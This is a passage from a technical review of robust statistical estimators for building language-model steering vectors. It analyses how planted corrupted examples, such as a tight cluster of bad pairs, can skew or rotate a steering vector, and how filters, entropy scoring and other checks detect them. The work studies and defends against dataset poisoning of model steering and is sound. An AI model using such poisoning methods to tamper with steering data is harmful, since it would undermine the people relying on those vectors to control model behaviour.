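2. Find the direction in which they vary most (the top eigenvector of the covariance) and the variance along it (the largest eigenvalue).
3. If that variance is close to what sound data would have, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far out each example lies in that direction, discard those that are further out than sound data should be, and go back to step 1.

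The filter can leave in bad examples that point in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel. It also discards some good examples, but Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, for Gaussian data, each pass can remove a set that is at least two-thirds bad. They also bound the error when the filter stops. If the largest variance in any direction is at most 1 + λ and at most a fraction ε of the data is bad, the sample mean is within a constant times √(ελ) of the true mean, plus an error close to the unavoidable minimum.

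Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) prove two guarantees for the filter against the stronger attacker in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. For sub-Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, the error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε), given about d/ε² examples. For data with variance at most σ² in every direction, the error is at most a constant times σ√ε, given about d/ε examples. Both example counts leave out constants and logarithms. Both error bounds match the floor for their kind of data, up to a constant.

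For exactly Gaussian data, the error floor is lower by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is only 1.5 at ε = 0.1. Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no fast algorithm can reach this lower floor against the stronger attacker.

When Diakonikolas and colleagues implemented the original filter as written, its cutoff was often too conservative to remove any outliers in realistic cases, so they tuned it until the filter discarded roughly a fraction ε of the data. They also tested a related filter for covariances on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, to which they had added fake points. It removed most of the fakes but also some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, so a method that relies on the majority could easily treat them as outliers. If a steering dataset had only a few genuine but unusual examples of a trait, such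 a filter could remove them too.

Lai and colleagues use variance differently, partly because the direction of greatest variance can mislead. An attacker can put a few bad examples far out on both sides of the mean, where they raise the variance but cancel in the average, and cluster the rest at right angles to them, where they are less conspicuous. The filter would remove the far-out examples first and find the others on a later pass. The method of Lai and colleagues first gives distant points less weight, then ranks all directions by variance and splits them in half. The attacker can add only a limited amount of variance, too little to raise it much in more than half of the directions, so the plain mean is accurate in the low-variance half. The method then repeats the procedure in the other half. With 4,096 dimensions, it takes 12 halvings to reach one dimension, where the method uses the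 ordinary median.

For Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, the estimator from Lai and colleagues has an error of a constant times εσ√log d and needs slightly more than d/ε² examples. For d = 4,096, √log d is 2.9. Lai and colleagues report that running it on 5,000 examples in 500 dimensions took a couple of seconds on a laptop.

Decoys also slow the filter down. If an attacker places bad examples in many perpendicular directions, the filter may need as many as d passes, and Dong and colleagues put its worst-case running time at about nd². Their alternative, quantum entropy scoring, examines all high-variance directions together. It gives each example x the score

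(x − m)ᵀ U (x − m)

where m is the mean, T marks the transpose, and U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ), with Σ the covariance and tr the sum of the diagonal entries. In effect, the score adds up the squared distances along the main directions of variance, weighted by the exponential of α times the variance in each. If three directions have variances of 5, 4 and 1 and α = 1, their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Two groups of bad examples, one in each of the first two directions, would thus both receive high scores. With α = 0 the score reflects only the distance from the mean, and with a very large α only the top direction counts, as in the ordinary filter.

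The basic procedure discards the examples with the highest scores and repeats until no direction has excessive variance. Dong and colleagues analyse a version that reweights the data between rounds and runs in time roughly proportional to nd. With probability 0.99, its error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n) for sub-Gaussian data with unit covariance. If the covariance is only bounded, the first term becomes √ε and the second gains logarithmic factors. The speed hardly matters for 800 examples, since even nd² is only about 13 billion steps.

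### What the Lee–Valiant theorem covers

Anderson and colleagues defend steering vectors with an estimator by Lee and Valiant, which works as follows:

1. Estimate a centre with the median of means, using a share γ of the examples.
2. Among the other examples, drop the t that lie furthest from this centre.
3. Average the remaining examples' displacements from the centre, with a small correction for those left out, and add the result to the centre.

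This takes time proportional to the size of the data. Lee and Valiant prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error is at most (1 + O(γ))√(T/n), where O(γ) is a constant times γ. Apart from the factor 1 + O(γ), this bound is the plain mean's typical error on clean data, but it holds with high confidence even when the distribution often produces extreme values.

The theorem assumes that all n examples are independent draws from one distribution with a finite covariance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who corrupts some of them. Lee and Valiant mention adversarial corruption only as a related problem that others have studied. *Beyond Catoni* supports this reading, since it splits the error into parts that depend on the dimension, the failure probability and the corruption, and credits Lee and Valiant with improving only the part that depends on the dimension.

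Even on clean data, no steering dataset meets the theorem's conditions. With the most lenient settings it allows, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 28 billion examples and an effective dimension (the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction) of at least 118 million. Lee and Valiant did not try to reduce these constants. With 28 billion examples, the estimator drops about 3.7 million, or 0.013%, far too few to remove 10% corruption.

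Anderson and Phillips replace the constants with practical values. They use half the data to find the centre and set t to the share of examples they expect to be bad. The theorem no longer applies to this estimator, though it may well be useful. It should work well on bad examples that lie far away and poorly on the cluster at distance 64. With that cluster, the first step moves the centre about 6.4 towards the bad examples, leaving them about 58 from the centre and the sound ones about 64. The estimator then drops sound examples, which increases the cluster's share of the rest. In experiments, Anderson and colleagues did find that the method repairs some corrupted steering vectors.

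### How many examples the guarantees need

A dataset of realistic size might have d = 4,096 and n = 800, with ε = 0.1 and a variance of 1 in every direction. The sampling error of a clean mean is then about √(d/n) = 2.3, and the cluster can add a shift of 6.4. The ideal robust error for sub-Gaussian data, again without its constant, is 0.15.

Reaching an error of 0.15 takes far more than 800 examples. Sampling error alone falls to ε = 0.1 only when n = d/ε², which is about 410,000 examples, or 512 times as many. With 800 examples, removing exactly the 80 bad ones would still leave an error of 2.4. A robust estimator therefore can't come near the 0.15 floor at this sample size, but it could still be worth using, because 2.4 is much lower than the 6.8 that the cluster and sampling cause together.

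The theorems guarantee little for this n and d. Zhu and colleagues' bound for the Tukey median in effect adds a constant times √(d/n) to ε, and it applies here only if that constant is below about 0.07. Dong and colleagues' bound holds for any n, but it includes an unspecified constant times √(d/n), which is 2.3 here. If that constant is 3, the bound is larger than the error the cluster causes in the plain mean.

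The filter has a more practical problem with small datasets. Diakonikolas and colleagues' code stops when the largest variance is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.7 in this case. But when there are fewer examples than dimensions, chance alone makes some directions look far more variable than they are. By a standard result on random matrices, the largest variance in 800 clean examples would be about (1 + √(d/n))² = 10.6, so the filter would treat clean data as corrupted. The cluster's variance of roughly 400 is still far above 10.6, which suggests that the method mainly needs a different threshold.

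Real activations don't have the same variance in every direction, either. If the covariance of the sound examples is known, the data can be rescaled to make the variances equal. Estimating the covariance from corrupted data is much harder. Diakonikolas and colleagues' guarantee for that task requires about d²/ε² examples, or 1.7 billion here. Without the covariance, the available error bound is σ√ε, where σ² is the variance in the most variable direction. This bound can be poor if a few directions vary much more than the rest. But if most of the variance lies in a few directions, the total variance T is much smaller than dσ², so the sampling error √(T/n) is smaller than in the worked example.

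### From an error in the means to a turn of the vector

These guarantees limit the distance between an estimated mean and the true one, while steering depends mainly on the direction of the difference. Let v be the true difference of means, and suppose the estimates of the positive and negative means are off by at most e₁ and e₂. The estimated difference is then within e = e₁ + e₂ of v. Picture a ball of radius e around the tip of v. The estimate that turns the vector most is the one where a line from the origin just touches the ball, so the angle θ satisfies

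sin θ ≤ e/|v|

as long as e is smaller than |v|. If e is larger, the ball contains the origin and the estimate could point anywhere. The projected norm is at least |v| − e. The table applies the bound to the worked example, with lengths in standard deviations.

| Source of error | Total error e | Largest turn if v has length 10 | Largest turn if v has length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal robust error in both means | 0.3 | 1.7° | 0.9° |
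| Sampling error in both means, 800 examples each | 4.5 | 27° | 13° |
| Cluster in the positive examples only | 6.4 | 40° | 19° |
| Clusters in both sets, shifting the means in opposite directions | 12.8 | No limit | 40° |

The bound overstates the typical effect of sampling error. In high dimensions, the two random errors are almost perpendicular to each other and to v, so their combined length is about 3.2 and they typically turn a vector of length 10 by 18 degrees. The bound is more realistic for an attacker, who can choose the direction of the error. A cluster exactly at right angles to v turns the same vector by 33 degrees, and one that also points slightly backwards turns it by the full 40 degrees.

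## Tests of robust estimators with fewer examples than dimensions

The theorems guarantee little for a few hundred examples in several hundred dimensions. In 500 dimensions with 10% corruption, the guarantee that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove for the filter requires about 50,000 examples. Anderson and Phillips, who carried out the main study with so few examples relative to dimensions, mostly used 500 examples.

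### Simulated data

In the standard simulation, the clean examples are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 500 dimensions, and 10% of the data are corrupted. The error is the distance from the estimate to the true mean, averaged over five runs. Other simulations vary the number of examples (20 to 5,020), the number of dimensions (20 to 1,020), or the share of corrupted data (up to 45%), one at a time. The basic attack is again a tight cluster at a distance of √d from the true mean.

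The benchmark is the mean of the inliers alone, which nobody can compute without knowing which examples are bad. The table shows errors on a simple corrupted dataset in 500 dimensions. The inliers' row is calculated as √(d/number of inliers), and the other rows are measured. Of the two methods that are new here, projected gradient descent adjusts a weight on each example to reduce the largest variance, and the semidefinite program keeps as much weight as possible while holding that variance under a cap.

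| Estimator | Error with 500 examples | Error with 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Mean of the inliers | 1.05 | 1.67 |
| Entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.08 | 1.68 |
| Method of Lai and colleagues | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Semidefinite program, corrected threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 |
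| Semidefinite program, original threshold | 1.62 | 5.62 |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |

The best estimators remove nearly all the error that the bad examples cause, even with 2.5 times as many dimensions as examples. The remaining error comes from sampling, so the benefit shrinks as the number of examples falls. Entropy scoring has 58% less error than the plain mean with 500 examples and 38% less with 200. Entropy scoring and the filter each take under a second, while projected gradient descent takes over a minute and the semidefinite program takes up to 20 minutes.

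### Why the original threshold fails

With the filter's original threshold, both the filter and entropy scoring stop only when the largest variance is below 1.69, if the user expects a corrupted fraction τ of 0.1. Clean data exceed this when examples are scarce, so Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

where t sets the safety margin. They use t = 10, which by their bound gives clean Gaussian data a chance of about 1 in 90,000 of exceeding the threshold.

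| Dimensions | Examples | Largest variance in clean data | Original threshold | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 6.7 | 1.69 | 10.8 |
| 500 | 500 | 4.0 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 1.2 | 1.69 | 1.3 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 10.6 | 1.69 | 13.1 |

With 50,000 examples, √(d/n) is only 0.1 and the original rule works. With 500 examples, it discards clean data, which lowers n and raises the expected variance further. Anderson and Phillips found that the original versions kept discarding until very few examples were left. The errors are consistent with this. In 500 dimensions, a single random example lies about 22.4 from the true mean, close to the error of 20.8 for uncorrected entropy scoring, and the filter's error of 13.5 is about what you'd get by averaging three examples. Clean data in 500 dimensions would pass the original rule only with about 5,500 or more examples.

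The corrected rule still detects the cluster easily, since it adds about 45 to the variance in 500 dimensions.

The published bound assumes at most 16 dimensions per example. A dataset of 20 pairs in 4,096 dimensions has about 205 per example, but the restriction seems unnecessary. It controls a term for the error of the sample mean, and measuring variance around the sample mean instead of the true mean can only make the variance smaller. Without the restriction, the threshold for those 20 examples would be about 308. Two coinciding bad examples at the usual distance would add about 369 to the variance and trigger the rule, but a single bad example at that distance would be indistinguishable from the other examples.

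### Other kinds of bad examples

Anderson and Phillips plot most of their remaining results without tabulating the errors, so the comparisons here are only rankings. Against the tight cluster, the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median and a simplified Lee–Valiant estimator all did much worse than the leading group in the table. With heavy corruption, they seemed to do worse than the plain mean. The earlier calculations for 4,096 dimensions predict this for both medians and the trimmed mean. When the bad examples lay 10 to 20 times further out, Lee–Valiant was almost as accurate as the mean of the inliers. It is good at removing obvious outliers but may not reliably do more than that.

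The median of means came close to the inliers' mean with ten blocks and 10% corruption, especially in large samples, which is harder to explain. If the examples were assigned to blocks at random, every block would contain bad examples, and more data wouldn't help. The result would make sense if the bad examples sit together in the dataset, so that most fall into one block and have little effect on the median. Anderson and Phillips say they "split the data into k chunks" but don't mention shuffling. They also found that three blocks worked better than ten above roughly 15% corruption, which would be expected if the bad examples had begun to fill a second block of the ten. Until someone repeats the test with shuffled data, this estimator's good results, here and on real embeddings, deserve little weight.

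An attacker who can only delete examples does much less damage. When Anderson and Phillips removed the most extreme examples in one direction, no estimator they tested beat the plain mean. None could recover the missing information, but losing it had little effect. Deleting the top 10% of a Gaussian in one direction moves its mean by about 0.2 standard deviations, far less than the sampling error of about 1 standard deviation with 500 examples in 500 dimensions.

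Users rarely know what fraction of their data is corrupted, so the estimators also have to work when the guessed fraction, τ, is wrong. Anderson and Phillips corrupted 20% of the data and varied τ from 1% to 46%. The results for the filter and entropy scoring hardly changed, and projected gradient descent did worse only when τ was too low. Lee–Valiant and the trimmed mean always discard a share of the data set by τ, so in some of the tests a high guess made them worse than the plain mean.

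The results also depended on how the uncorrupted data were distributed. When extreme values were common (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), the leading estimators were more accurate than the mean of the uncorrupted data. When the uncorrupted data came from three separate groups, the filter, projected gradient descent and the method of Lai and colleagues became less accurate as corruption rose. Anderson and Phillips suggest that these methods may have discarded a whole group as outliers. The same could happen with a steering dataset that covers a trait in several distinct settings.

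### Real embeddings

Embeddings are vectors that a model computes for words or images. Their variance differs between directions, and nobody knows it in advance. Anderson and Phillips tested three kinds, each time mixing one category into another:

- Language models: the word "field" in 400 sentences, with the meaning of farmland as the inliers and a field of study as the outliers. The embeddings came from MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT and had 384 to 768 dimensions.
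- Image models: 1,000 pictures of cats, with pictures of dogs as the outliers, in 512 to 2,048 dimensions.
- Word vectors: 100 pleasant words, with unpleasant words as the outliers. These came from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and had 50 to 300 dimensions.

| Estimator | Language models | Image models | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy scoring, corrected, with a cap on discards | Nearly matches the inliers' mean | Nearly matches the inliers' mean | Best in 200 and 300 dimensions, but well short of the inliers' mean |
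| Lee–Valiant, simplified | Nearly matches the inliers' mean, except on MiniLM | No better than the plain mean in most tests | Somewhat better than the plain mean |
| Method of Lai and colleagues | Helps only at high corruption, and not in every model | About equal to the plain mean, worse at low corruption | Much worse at low corruption, slightly better at high |
| Filter, corrected | Fails badly | Fails badly | About equal to the plain mean |

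Of the estimators that did best in the simulations, only entropy scoring kept its advantage. Projected gradient descent usually did about as well as the plain mean on images and slightly better on word vectors. The filter still failed on images with 5,000 examples in 512 dimensions, so lack of data doesn't explain the failures.

Uneven variance is a more likely cause. To use the corrected threshold, Anderson and Phillips rescaled the embeddings so that the average variance over all directions was 1. With 400 examples in 768 dimensions, the threshold is 8.3, so any direction with more than about 1.1% of the total variance triggers the filter, even in clean data. With 800 examples in 4,096 dimensions, 0.3% would be enough. On uncorrupted "field" embeddings, the filter did much worse than the plain mean, which no estimator clearly beat.

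Entropy scoring uses the same threshold but also stops once it has discarded more than 2τ of the data. Without this cap, the threshold didn't stop the discarding in time on MiniLM and BERT embeddings, and the method did worse than the plain mean. The capped method worked because its scores ranked the bad examples highly. The same cap barely helped the filter, which ranks examples along a single direction. However, the cap makes the guess for τ more important, since a guess that is too low stops the method before it has removed enough examples.

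The language-model test is also easier than a real application, because it measures error from the average of all 400 farmland embeddings, the same embeddings that supply the inliers. This leaves out most of the sampling error. Lee–Valiant did well in this test, but when Anderson and Phillips swapped the two meanings of "field", its error on MiniLM was clearly larger than that of the inliers' mean at every level of corruption.

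### Later work

No later study seems to have repeated this comparison on simulated data. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, improve the theory by proving error bounds for four methods that reweight examples, including a relative of projected gradient descent. The bounds hold as long as the methods may remove less than one third of the total weight. The sampling term is again √(T/n), so having fewer examples than dimensions isn't an obstacle in itself. If the total variance T were 100 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, 800 examples would give a sampling term of 0.35, compared with 2.3 when every direction has a variance of 1. But when the covariance is unknown, as it is for activations, the bounds include another term proportional to the square root of the corrupted fraction. The paper's simulations use 500 examples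 in only 5 and 10 dimensions, so they don't test the case with fewer examples than dimensions.

At the other extreme, *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026) uses 10 examples per class, one or three outliers, and up to 40,000 coordinates. However, its experiments check formulas for a linear classifier.

### From a better mean to a better steering vector

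A simulation can measure error exactly because the true mean is known, but it can't show whether an error of that size changes what a model does. That depends first on the length of the steering vector. Suppose that only the positive examples are corrupted, in the setting with 500 examples and 500 dimensions, and that the errors are at right angles to the true difference of means. If that difference has length 10, replacing the plain mean with entropy scoring reduces the angle between the estimated and true vectors from about 15 degrees to 8. If it has length 3, the angle falls from 42 degrees to 26, which is still larger than the plain mean's 15 degrees at length 10.

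Distance also weights all directions equally. A small error that points towards another trait may change a model's output more than a large error in a direction that hardly affects the output. On real steering data, Anderson and colleagues found that most robust estimators were ineffective and that Lee–Valiant was the most consistent. They also found that entropy scoring, which did best in the tests described here, often flagged nothing.

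Tests that estimate one mean at a time also do not reveal a problem that arises with contrastive pairs. A robust estimator applied separately to the positive and negative examples may discard one half of a pair and keep the other, so what the two texts share no longer cancels when the means are subtracted. In the four-pair toy dataset, dropping only the positive example of pair 3 changes the vector from (4, 0) to (4.5, −1), which rotates it by about 13 degrees even though no example is corrupted. Dropping the whole pair gives (4.33, 0), which has the correct direction. Running the estimator on the paired differences would avoid the problem.

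## Anomalies that arise without an attacker

A steering dataset that nobody has tampered with still gives an imperfect vector. The dataset has a limited number of examples, a few of their tokens may have extreme activations, and the positive examples may share a topic as well as the trait. These faults are the baseline for judging how much damage planted examples do.

### Sampling noise

Two people who collect different examples of the same trait will get different vectors. If the examples are independent draws from a distribution with covariance Σ, the mean of N examples has an expected squared distance from the true mean of

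tr(Σ)/N

where tr(Σ) is T, the total variance over all coordinates. Doubling N halves the squared error, which makes the typical error about 29% shorter.

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that directions learned by logistic regression stabilise at the same 1/N rate. Researchers find a concept activation vector, the direction for a concept such as "striped", by comparing examples of the concept with random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each value, in models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in all of them, including SmolLM2, a small generative language model.

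Here N is the number of random examples. The concept examples stay fixed because they are hard to collect. Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50 per concept. Someone building a steering vector samples both sets, so both add noise. With 50 examples in each set and equal variances, the squared error of the difference is T/50 + T/50. Raising the number of random examples to 300 cuts this error by 42%, and no number of random examples could cut it by more than half.

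With n contrastive pairs, sampling noise typically turns the vector away from the true vector v by an angle θ with tan θ = √(T/n)/|v|, where T is the total variance of the paired differences. The angle is smaller when the differences agree more closely. In the table, agreement is measured by the average cosine similarity between the differences and v, and the differences are assumed to have about the same length.

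| Pairs | Typical turn, average cosine similarity 0.5 | Typical turn, average cosine similarity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21° | 48° |
| 100 | 10° | 26° |
| 150 | 8° | 22° |
| 500 | 4.4° | 12° |
| 800 | 3.5° | 10° |

With 20 scattered pairs, sampling error alone rotates the vector as far as corrupting 10% of the pairs would if the bad pairs' differences were ten times as long as v. With 800 pairs, the same corruption would rotate it almost five times as far as sampling error does.

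Braun's comparison of smaller samples with 500-pair vectors on Llama 2 is consistent with this pattern. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity reached 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. But the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, so the two vectors share some of their noise, which inflates their similarity. A dataset that only just reaches 0.95 at 150 pairs is about as scattered as the last column assumes. Its 150-pair vector is about 22 degrees from the direction that unlimited data would give, rather than the 18 degrees that a similarity of 0.95 implies, and the 500-pair vector is about 12 degrees from that direction.

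Steering improves over a similar range. In *VSPO* (2026), which uses steering vectors to help train language models, a score for expertise rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then began to level off. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that vectors for a vegan persona tolerated higher steering strengths when they came from more examples. Noise would explain this, because a higher strength multiplies both the trait and the noise, and in a vector from 20 scattered pairs the noise component is slightly longer than the trait component.

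Bas and Novak also saw the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrink as they added examples. This too is expected, because noise makes an estimated vector longer, with an average squared length of |v|² + T/n. The vector estimated from 20 pairs would be about 1.5 times as long as the true one, so a long vector doesn't indicate good data.

A stable vector may still depend heavily on the prompt format. When Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question and left out the answer, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 in most datasets. But across seven prompt formats, vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86, and no format steered clearly better than the rest. Collecting more pairs in one format would not reveal these differences.

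### Bootstrap checks on small datasets

Few builders have 500 spare pairs to compare against, but they can use the bootstrap instead, which needs no new data. They draw pairs from the dataset with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recompute the direction, and repeat the process many times.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 200 resamples to check the stability of probes for six kinds of moral content, such as care and loyalty. Each probe had 32 training pairs in 2,048 dimensions. In the first six layers of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity with the original probe was between 0.74 and 0.80. In the later layers it was mostly above 0.80, the paper's threshold for a stable direction. The probes were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate in all layers, so the lower stability of the early directions did not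 show up in their accuracy.

A threshold of 0.8 is low, though, because a resample reuses the original examples and therefore much of their noise. Even if the differences between contrasting examples are pure noise in unrelated directions, the expected bootstrap similarity is about 0.71 for a difference of means and about 0.80 for a classifier that maximises the gap between the two classes. Reblitz-Richardson's probes classify new texts correctly, so they do detect something real, but the bootstrap is weak evidence that their directions are accurate.

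Splitting the pairs into two halves and comparing the vectors computed from each half avoids the problem, because the halves share no examples. The table compares the two checks for a difference of means, again with an average cosine similarity of 0.2 among the differences.

| Dataset | Similarity to the true direction | Bootstrap similarity | Similarity between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
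| 20 pairs | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 150 pairs | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 800 pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The similarity between the vectors from the two halves understates how close the full vector is to the true direction, because each half has fewer pairs and both vectors are noisy. If the similarity between the halves is c, the full vector's similarity to the true direction is about √(2c/(1 + c)).

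### Extreme activations

In transformers, a few tokens have activations far larger than the rest, known as massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds them most consistently at the first token of a text, and also at delimiters such as full stops and newlines. The first token can draw information only from itself, so attention transforms it the same way in every prompt, and delimiters are in nearly the same situation. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary can trigger the effect.

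A few such tokens can distort an average. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the arithmetic mean of token activations with the geometric median, which a few distant points can't move far. The two agreed closely in 15 of 19 models. In the other four, a small share of tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. In three of those four, the mean also pointed in a different direction, 44 to 73 degrees from the median (a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.29).

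The distorted means caused problems for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many separate features. Subtracting the average activation first should keep more of those features usable. In ModernBERT, Simon and colleagues found that 55% of the features never activated at the start of training when they subtracted nothing, 89% when they subtracted the mean, and none when they subtracted the median.

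The four affected models are two versions of DINOv3, a vision model, and two sizes of ModernBERT, a text encoder that represents text but doesn't write it. The mean and median agreed in the only models in the comparison that generate ordinary text, GPT-2 and two small Pythia models, but this is weak evidence about today's much larger models. The geometric median is already an option for steering those larger models, since *Steering Awareness* (2025) includes it among its methods for building steering vectors.

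Even when the mean of all tokens is badly distorted, a steering vector may not be, because it is the difference between two averages. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that a massive activation in Qwen3-4B keeps nearly the same length and direction whatever the input. It therefore cancels in the subtraction if it has the same weight in the positive and negative averages.

If the builder averages over all tokens of each text, the first token can have a different weight in the positive and negative averages. Suppose its activation is 100 times as long as an ordinary one, and the positive text has 20 tokens and the negative one 25. The first token then contributes 100/20 = 5 times the length of an ordinary activation to the positive average and 100/25 = 4 times to the negative one, so the difference between them includes a first-token component as long as an ordinary activation.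 Over many pairs this averages out if the longer text is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but not if the positive texts are usually shorter.

Careless processing could also distort a steering vector. Many models expect a special token at the start of every text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that massive activations disappear from Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models when this token is missing. If a script added the token to the positive texts but not to the negative ones, the steering vector would contain the full massive activations.

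Windows-style line endings alone reversed the sign of a headline result during work on *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which studies probes for whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. The line endings remained in the text after it passed through a spreadsheet file, and they changed how the model split the text into tokens. This happened even though the paper averages activations only after dropping the starting token and any tokens that are purely whitespace.

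Reading the activation at a single chosen token, such as the answer letter that Panickssery and colleagues use, avoids most of these problems. Braun plotted the lengths of 500 paired differences at that token for each of the 36 behaviours. The distributions were roughly bell-shaped, with only a slight excess of long differences. In a scattered dataset of 500 pairs, one difference would have to be about 18 times the ordinary length to turn the vector by 10 degrees, and the distributions show no sign of differences that long. At the answer token of this model, at least, accidental outliers seem to be a smaller problem than having too few pairs.

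### Skewed topics

Suppose that a share p of the positive examples and a share q of the negative ones are about cooking, and that the trait changes activations in the same way whatever the topic. The difference of means is then

v + (p − q)t

where t is the average activation of cooking texts minus that of texts on other topics. Pairs in which both texts have the same topic make p equal to q, so the topic cancels. But if 90% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones are about cooking, 0.7t remains. With t as long as v and at right angles to it, the vector turns by 35 degrees. Replacing examples with ones for another trait would have the same effect only if about 41% of the pairs were bad.

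Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this kind of skew on ten concepts from AxBench. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. They then compared several ways of computing the vector:

- Difference of means uses a neutral set as the negative examples.
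- Grand-mean centring subtracts the average of all the concepts' averages instead.
- A label-informed correction takes the grand-mean vector and removes its component along the known topic direction. It serves as a benchmark, since builders rarely have such labels.
- The proposed method, contrastive covariance steering, looks for directions along which the target concept's examples vary a lot and those of other concepts vary little. It keeps only the part of the grand-mean vector that lies along these directions.

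| Method | Score, balanced topics | Score, skewed topics | Cosine similarity with the topic direction under skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean centring | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Proposed projection | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Label-informed correction | – | 0.583 | 0 by design |

The scores are on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. Under skew, the topic part of the grand-mean vector was about 1.6 times as long as the rest, so the vector steered more towards the topic than the concept. The projection avoided most of the loss without using topic labels.

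Before projection, the ordinary difference of means probably performs worse than grand-mean centring. In Xenos and colleagues' full AxBench tests, with no planted skew, it scored lower in all three models. Projection also helped it more, raising its score by 0.28 to 0.36, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 for grand-mean centring. The projection needs examples of other concepts, but 5 to 10 of these gave most of the benefit. It presumably can't remove a topic if the other concepts' examples don't vary in that topic.

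No outlier detector would flag the skewed dataset. Every example shows the trait, so the corrupted fraction is zero. Most examples come from the dominant topic and lie close to the mean. The few from other topics are the most useful for correcting the skew, but they lie furthest out, so a method that discards distant examples would remove them first. Removing all of them would raise p from 0.9 to 1 and the turn in the cooking example from 35 to 39 degrees.

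The filter's variance test fails as well. A topic that makes up a share p of the examples adds p(1 − p)|t|² to the variance along t. This is 0.16|t|² when the topic makes up a fifth of the data and 0.09|t|² when it makes up nine tenths, so the data dominated by the topic look cleaner.

If the topics are known, a simple remedy is to average the examples within each topic first and then average over topics. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), which steers speech recognition models, does this with speakers so that people with many recordings don't dominate. The balanced average would be noisier, though. With 90 examples on one topic and 10 spread over four others, it would be about as noisy as an ordinary mean of 16 examples.

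The negative examples can introduce a shared direction too. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six unrelated properties, including tense, number and sentiment. When each property had its own matched neutral texts, the six directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.013. The average rose to 0.53 when all six probes used the same 40 neutral statements. Much of each direction then came from the contrast with those statements, although none of them was wrong.

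### What a builder can check

Comparing vectors computed from random halves of the data measures sampling noise, and a low similarity is a good reason to collect more pairs. The comparison misses any fault that both halves contain. If 90% of the positive examples are about cooking, about 90% are in each half, and both vectors point in a similar wrong direction. The comparison also misses planted examples of another trait if there are many of them. A strong skew can raise the similarity, since the topic adds a consistent component to both vectors.

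Leaving out one pair at a time finds single influential examples. It doesn't require running the model again, because removing pair i changes the average difference by

(average difference − dᵢ)/(n − 1)

where dᵢ is that pair's difference. In the toy data with (0, 8) in place of pair 3, leaving out the bad pair turns the vector by 32 degrees, while leaving out any other pair turns it by 6 to 13 degrees. But bad pairs can hide each other. If (0, 8) also takes the place of pair 4, leaving out either bad pair turns the vector by 18 degrees, not much more than the 12 to 13 degrees for a sound one. Builders therefore need to leave out whole groups as well, for instance everything from one source, contributor or topic.

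Comparing the mean with the geometric median would catch the distortion that Simon and colleagues found, and they needed only 500 tokens to compute the median. For steering, it makes most sense to compare the mean and median of the paired differences, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share. A large gap means that a few long differences strongly influence the mean. A small gap is weaker evidence, because a tight cluster at an ordinary distance or a topic that most of the positive examples share moves both estimates.

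A builder can check for skew by testing whether something much simpler than the model's activations separates the positive texts from the negative ones. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* ran this test on its datasets for evaluation awareness and refusal. Counts of individual words separated the classes almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 out of 1 on both datasets. Text length alone scored 0.799 for refusal and 0.595 for evaluation awareness. A probe trained on such data could reach high accuracy by detecting vocabulary.

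This test gives false alarms when the trait naturally shows in the words, as it often does with harmful requests. It can also miss differences that depend on word order or meaning. A tally of topics on each side helps tell these cases apart, but only for topics the builder thought to count.

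## Experiments that corrupt steering datasets on purpose

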